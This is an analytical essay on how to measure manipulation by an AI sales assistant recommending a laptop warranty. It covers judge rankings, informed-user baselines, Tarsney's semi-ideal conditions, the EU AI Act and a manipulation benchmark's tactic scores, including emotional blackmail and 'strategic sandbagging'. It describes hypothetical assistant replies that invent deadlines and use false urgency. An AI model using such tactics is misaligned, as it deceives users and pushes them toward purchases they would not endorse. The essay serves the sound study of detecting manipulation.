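Suppose the plain list of terms scores 0, the actual warranty reply scores 1 and a reply with an invented deadline scores 3. Judges will then call the actual reply more manipulative than the plain list 73% of the time, and the deadline reply more manipulative than the actual one 88% of the time. Adding 5 to every score changes neither percentage, because both depend only on the differences between scores. The judges' choices are therefore equally consistent with all three replies being innocent and with all three being manipulative. The zero point is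 only a convention, and software usually sets it at the average score or at the score of one chosen reply.

The gap between two replies' scores measures how reliably judges notice a difference between them, not how large it is. If every judge can see that one reply is slightly pushier than another, the gap between their scores will be very large.

Asking judges to rate each reply separately allows a scale with a real zero, but that zero can be lost when the ratings are compared. In a study by Yue and colleagues, judges scored conversations on 15 manipulation tactics, each from 0 (no evidence of the tactic) to 10, for a maximum total of 150. An AI judge gave most conversations between 20 and 40. The 14 human raters used the scale very differently, and some gave totals anywhere from 0 to 120. The researchers therefore rescaled each person's scores to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1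 before comparing them with the AI judge's. This removes differences in strictness, but it also removes the original zero, because a rater who found almost nothing manipulative ends up with the same average as one who found manipulation everywhere. Even after rescaling, the human and AI scores had a correlation of only 0.459, which means they shared about a fifth of their variance.

Anchored best–worst scaling, a method from market research, adds an absolute judgment to rankings. Judges see perhaps four replies at a time and pick the most and the least manipulative, which settles five of the six pairwise comparisons. These choices alone would give only relative scores, so after each set the judges also say whether all, some or none of the four replies are manipulative.

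The model treats the judges' threshold as an extra item with its own score, β_0. "All" means that the judge placed every reply in the set above the threshold, and "none" means that the judge placed every reply below it. "Some" means that the judge placed the reply picked as most manipulative above the threshold and the one picked as least manipulative below it. If β_0 is 2 in the example, judges would place the plain list above the threshold in 12% of judgments, the actual reply in 27% and the deadline reply in 73%. Adding a constant to the replies' scores but not to β_0 would now change these predictions, so the scale has a fixed point.

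Anchoring uses the judges' opinion as its fixed point, however. Judges who don't know about the free guarantee cannot fault the reply for omitting it. They may also be more lenient towards a mild sales pitch when the other three replies in the set are outrageous. Different groups may also have different thresholds, as the disagreement between experts and lay raters over Google DeepMind's harder cases suggests. Anchoring can support the limited verdict that most of these judges would call a reply manipulative, but someone still has to explain why these judges should decide.

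### Zero influence and zero manipulation

A control group seems to offer a more objective zero point for a reply's influence on sales, but not for manipulation, because honest information can raise sales too. If 20% of users buy with no reply and 40% buy after the assistant's reply, the reply's influence is 20 percentage points. A reply after which 20% buy has no influence on total sales.

Zero influence on sales doesn't rule out manipulation either. An invented deadline might hurry one user in ten into buying and put off another one in ten who would otherwise have bought. Sales would stay at 20%, although the lie had changed the decisions of a fifth of users. The control group is also a poor standard for good judgment, since some of its users buy because they don't know about the free guarantee, and others decline because they don't know about accidental damage.

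A more useful reference point is what users would do if they were well informed and had time to think. Suppose the researcher recruits another group and gives them the policy, the laptop's guarantee, repair statistics, prices of similar cover, and as much time as they need. The table combines the invented results so far with two possible results for this group.

| What users saw | Share who buy | If 25% of informed, unhurried users would buy | If 42% would buy |
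|---|---|---|---|
| No reply | 20% | 5 points under | 22 points under |
| Median of the 20 samples | 30% | 5 points over | 12 points under |
| Rewording without urgency | 31% | 6 points over | 11 points under |
| Reply actually given | 40% | 15 points over | 2 points under |
| Best reply found | 52% | 27 points over | 10 points over |

The order of the replies is the same in both cases. But if 25% is the right reference point, the actual reply leads far too many users to buy warranties, and if 42% is right, it leads slightly too few to buy them. We can't tell from the first two columns which is right. With 1,000 users in each group, the researcher could estimate the 15-point overshoot to within about four points. Adding that one group would help more in reaching a verdict than hundreds of further samples.

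As with harm, the totals don't show individual decisions. If 25 of every 100 users would buy when informed, at least 15 of the 40 who buy after the reply, and possibly all 40, would have declined with full information. If 42 would buy when informed, the number could be anything from 0 to 40. A large overshoot is therefore good evidence that the reply misled some users, but a reply could also mislead users without producing an overshoot.

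The researcher could narrow the range by letting the same users decide after the reply, then giving them the full information and asking them to decide again. But people who have already bought something may defend their choice.

### Semi-ideal conditions

The reference point in the table is close to one that Tarsney (2024) proposes in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*. A person is in "semi-ideal conditions" for a choice if she has seen all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given how hard the choice is. Tarsney counts a statement as manipulative if it tends to move her behaviour further from what she would endorse under those conditions.

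The conditions are only "semi-ideal" because Tarsney doesn't assume that the person reasons well, draws the right conclusions or knows anything beyond the public record. Tarsney leaves out these assumptions deliberately, because nobody can observe what a perfectly rational customer would do, but a researcher can put real customers in something close to semi-ideal conditions and record what they do.

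An informed person "endorses" what she thinks is appropriate for herself in her actual, uninformed situation, which is not always what she would do now. For example, someone who has studied the policy no longer needs to read it, but she may well think that her uninformed self should have read it before paying. Asking only "Would you buy?" would miss this answer.

Tarsney designed the definition so that we can apply it without knowing what an AI system believes or intends. It also covers influence that people notice, such as advertising, and statements that mislead without being false. It needs three measurements: what people choose without the AI, what they choose after its output, and what they endorse when informed. In the warranty case, these are the row for no reply, the row for the actual reply and the reference point, so the definition doesn't use the sampled or searched replies.

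Measuring from the starting point can change the result. If the reference point is 25%, the actual reply moves the group from 5 points below it to 15 above, which is further away. If it is 42%, the best reply found moves the group from 22 points below to 10 above, which is closer, even though at least 10 users in 100 then buy a warranty they would not want if informed. Tarsney's definition concerns the person addressed, not a group average, so a fairer test counts the people whom the reply moves from an option they would endorse to one they would not.

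Users' decisions can depend on the order and wording of the information they receive. For example, 25% of unhurried users might buy after reading one faithful summary of the warranty, and 33% after reading another. The overshoot would then lie between 7 and 15 points, and the researcher should report that range. Asking users to read everything relevant on the internet instead of a summary wouldn't solve the problem, because a search engine would then choose the order.

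A deeper objection is that the definition depends only on results. Suppose the assistant invents a deadline, and every customer who hurries to buy because of it would have endorsed the purchase on reflection. The reply would not count as manipulative with respect to that choice, though many people would say the assistant had manipulated the customers for their own good. Tarsney could answer that the reply is still deceptive, because it leaves customers with a false belief about the deadline.

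Tarsney himself thinks that direct testing is "not remotely realistic" at scale. It would take thousands of hours for a single model, and companies can cheaply make new variants. Testing one question about one warranty would take only 500 hours, with 1,000 users spending half an hour each. But an assistant answers many questions, and the test would have to be repeated for each one.

As a substitute, he proposes "defensive systems", AI models that would flag misleading statements and add context. Developers could train them on how people's beliefs and choices change after long inquiry, perhaps once for each generation of AI. The reference point would then be a model's prediction of what informed people would choose, and that prediction could be wrong in the same ways as a reward model's prediction of what will persuade them.

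### The user's welfare

Another possible anchor is whether the reply leaves the user better or worse off. For a warranty, this looks like simple arithmetic. If a typical repair costs £300 (an invented figure), a £60 warranty pays for itself on average only for someone with more than a 20% chance of needing a repair. A customer with a 10% chance pays £60 for an expected benefit of £30.

On this basis almost nobody should buy, and the reference point would be close to zero. But a student who couldn't raise £300 at short notice might reasonably pay £60 to avoid the risk, and an anxious person might value not having to think about it. Whoever sets the standard has to decide how much these reasons count.

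Tarsney rejects such a standard because it could permit, or even require, paternalism. An AI system that aimed at people's real good might exaggerate the short-term benefits of exercise so that they exercise more. To distinguish well-meant deception from other deception, developers or regulators would have to make controversial judgments about what is good for people, and he does not want AI systems to promote the values of developers or regulators in this way.

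His own account may not fully avoid the difficulty. If a man who exercises because of the exaggeration would endorse exercising on reflection, the account implies that the exaggeration did not manipulate that choice. Unlike a welfare test, though, it lets the man's own considered view decide the matter, which seems an advantage when people disagree about what is good for them. Welfare is also hard to separate from luck. Honest advice to skip the warranty leaves a customer worse off if the laptop breaks, and a lie can leave the same customer better off.

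### The test in European law

The European Union's AI Act also compares people's decisions with those they would otherwise have made. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if those techniques aim at, or result in, a material distortion of people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must thereby cause "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

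The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain the Commission's reading of this text but do not bind the courts. Under them, a case must meet four conditions: someone markets or uses an AI system, the system uses one of the techniques, the technique materially distorts behaviour, and significant harm follows or is likely. They also require a plausible causal link from the technique to the distortion and the harm, which the Future of Privacy Forum counts as a fifth condition in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Nobody needs to have intended the distortion, and the prohibition can apply even when people are aware of the technique, if they cannot resist it.

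"Otherwise" needs a baseline, and the guidelines use at least three. One passage refers to what people would have decided without the manipulative technique. Another, about deceptive chatbots, refers to behaviour that would not have occurred without the interaction. A third describes manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not have made if fully aware of the influences on them.

For the warranty, removing the urgency gives a difference of 9 points, and removing the whole conversation gives 20. For the third baseline, the researcher would tell a new group that the shop has instructed its assistant to sell. If 34% of them bought the warranty (another invented figure), the difference would be 6 points. Each of these tests needs only one comparison condition, so the law does not require a list of everything the assistant could have said.

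It doesn't require a particular percentage either. The guidelines borrow the average consumer from consumer law, meaning someone reasonably well informed, observant and careful, and state that this is not a statistical test. Courts and authorities have to judge how the typical person would react. They can use behavioural evidence, and a likely effect is enough. If the system tailors its messages to individuals, they may also consider how it affects a specific person. The experiments above could therefore inform a legal verdict, but a result of 9 or 20 points would not settle it.

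The warranty reply would probably fall outside the ban anyway, because the ban covers manipulative systems only if they are likely to cause significant harm, and £60 is unlikely to qualify. Under the guidelines, it matters how many people a practice affects, how vulnerable they are and whether the harm is reversible, but the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law on misleading sales methods, has no such threshold and fits the case better. If the assistant aimed the pitch at older customers, a different part of Article 5 might apply, since the guidelines give selling unnecessary insurance to older people as an example of exploiting vulnerability.

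Little practice so far shows how authorities will apply any of this. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), from May of that year, gave 2 August 2026 as the date for the enforcement rules. National governments told the Commission that they still lacked concrete cases to judge how well the prohibitions work. An amendment on a different subject took effect on 2 December 2026. It adds separate bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or produce child sexual abuse material, as Jarovsky explains in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

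### Judging the tactic

All the anchors so far compare what people did with what they might have done. Many philosophers and lawyers would object that manipulation concerns how a reply works on someone, which we can see without asking what else the assistant could have said. A fraudster who tells the mildest lie he can think of has still lied, even if the victim would have handed over the money anyway.

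Kenton and colleagues also define manipulation by an AI agent without referring to other replies it could have given. The human's response must benefit the agent, and it must have one of three causes: the communication bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person was under pressure because the agent would penalize them for not complying. *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods*, an opinion piece on an early draft of the Act, likewise asks whether a system gave users information for a better decision, briefly changed their emotions or altered their preferences for its own ends.

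Lists of forbidden tactics apply this idea, and a judge can check a single reply against them. The benchmark by Yue and colleagues has 15 tactics, with rules for recognising each. For false urgency, the judge looks for time pressure that leaves the user no chance to reflect and check, including phrases such as "must act immediately". The warranty reply tells the user to buy right now, before anything goes wrong, so it would probably receive at least a low score for false urgency.

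Lawyers use such lists as well. Zhong et al. (2024), in *Regulating AI*, identified three subliminal and five manipulative techniques from psychology and behavioural economics to help people apply Article 5. According to Euronews' *EU to blacklist ten online design 'traps', leaked draft shows* (2026), the EU is also preparing a list of banned designs for websites and apps. With a list, a shop can know in advance what it may not do, which is difficult under a standard that depends on how customers react.

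The rules of Yue and colleagues often rely on an unstated comparison with a normal or better reply. "Exaggerated" empathy is more than the situation calls for. An assistant that withholds a solution must have had one to give, and an assistant that hides alternatives must have left out options it could have mentioned. Two judges who imagine different replies may disagree about the tactic without noticing why. Writing out the imagined reply, or using a sampled or reworded reply as an example of it, would at least reveal the reason.

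The benchmark's results suggest that some of these judgments are unreliable. Each tested model talked with another model playing the user. When the researchers told one tested model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to be objective and complete and to respect the user's autonomy, its average scores for creating dependency and for emotional blackmail each fell by more than a point, but its score for "strategic sandbagging" (hiding a preference behind a show of neutrality) rose. The researchers suggest that this rise may reflect more cautious wording rather than harmful manipulation. Real and feigned neutrality can look the same in a reply. This judge could also read the model's written reasoning, but a customer or an outside critic usually cannot.

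The judge's threshold was also very low. Its instructions were never to give a zero lightly, and to count even one extra sentence of empathy if the model had planned it as a tactic. A score above zero on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reply is manipulative in the ordinary sense.

Bypassing deliberation raises a similar problem. Tarsney points out that someone may accept advice without deliberating because the adviser is very trustworthy, and that an appeal to intuition can lead to a wise choice. Most people follow a good doctor's advice without checking the evidence, and wouldn't call the doctor manipulative. To distinguish this kind of trust from exploitation, we seem to need either to look at the result, as Tarsney argues, or to apply some standard for how people ought to deliberate.

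Researchers can identify some tactics without comparing replies. For example, asking the shop when the offer ends is enough to show whether the assistant invented a deadline. Verdicts based on tactics are therefore most secure for false statements, and less secure the more the fault lies in emphasis, tone or omission.

The urgent sentence in the warranty reply lies between these extremes. It isn't false, since the laptop could break tomorrow. But suppose customers can add the warranty at any time in the first month, and one laptop in ten needs a repair within three years. If faults are spread evenly, the chance of one during a week's delay is about one in 1,600, and the free guarantee would cover many of those. The advice to hurry then has almost no basis and mainly stops the customer from checking. But if the shop sells the warranty only at the checkout, the same sentence is a fair warning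 that the customer must decide now.
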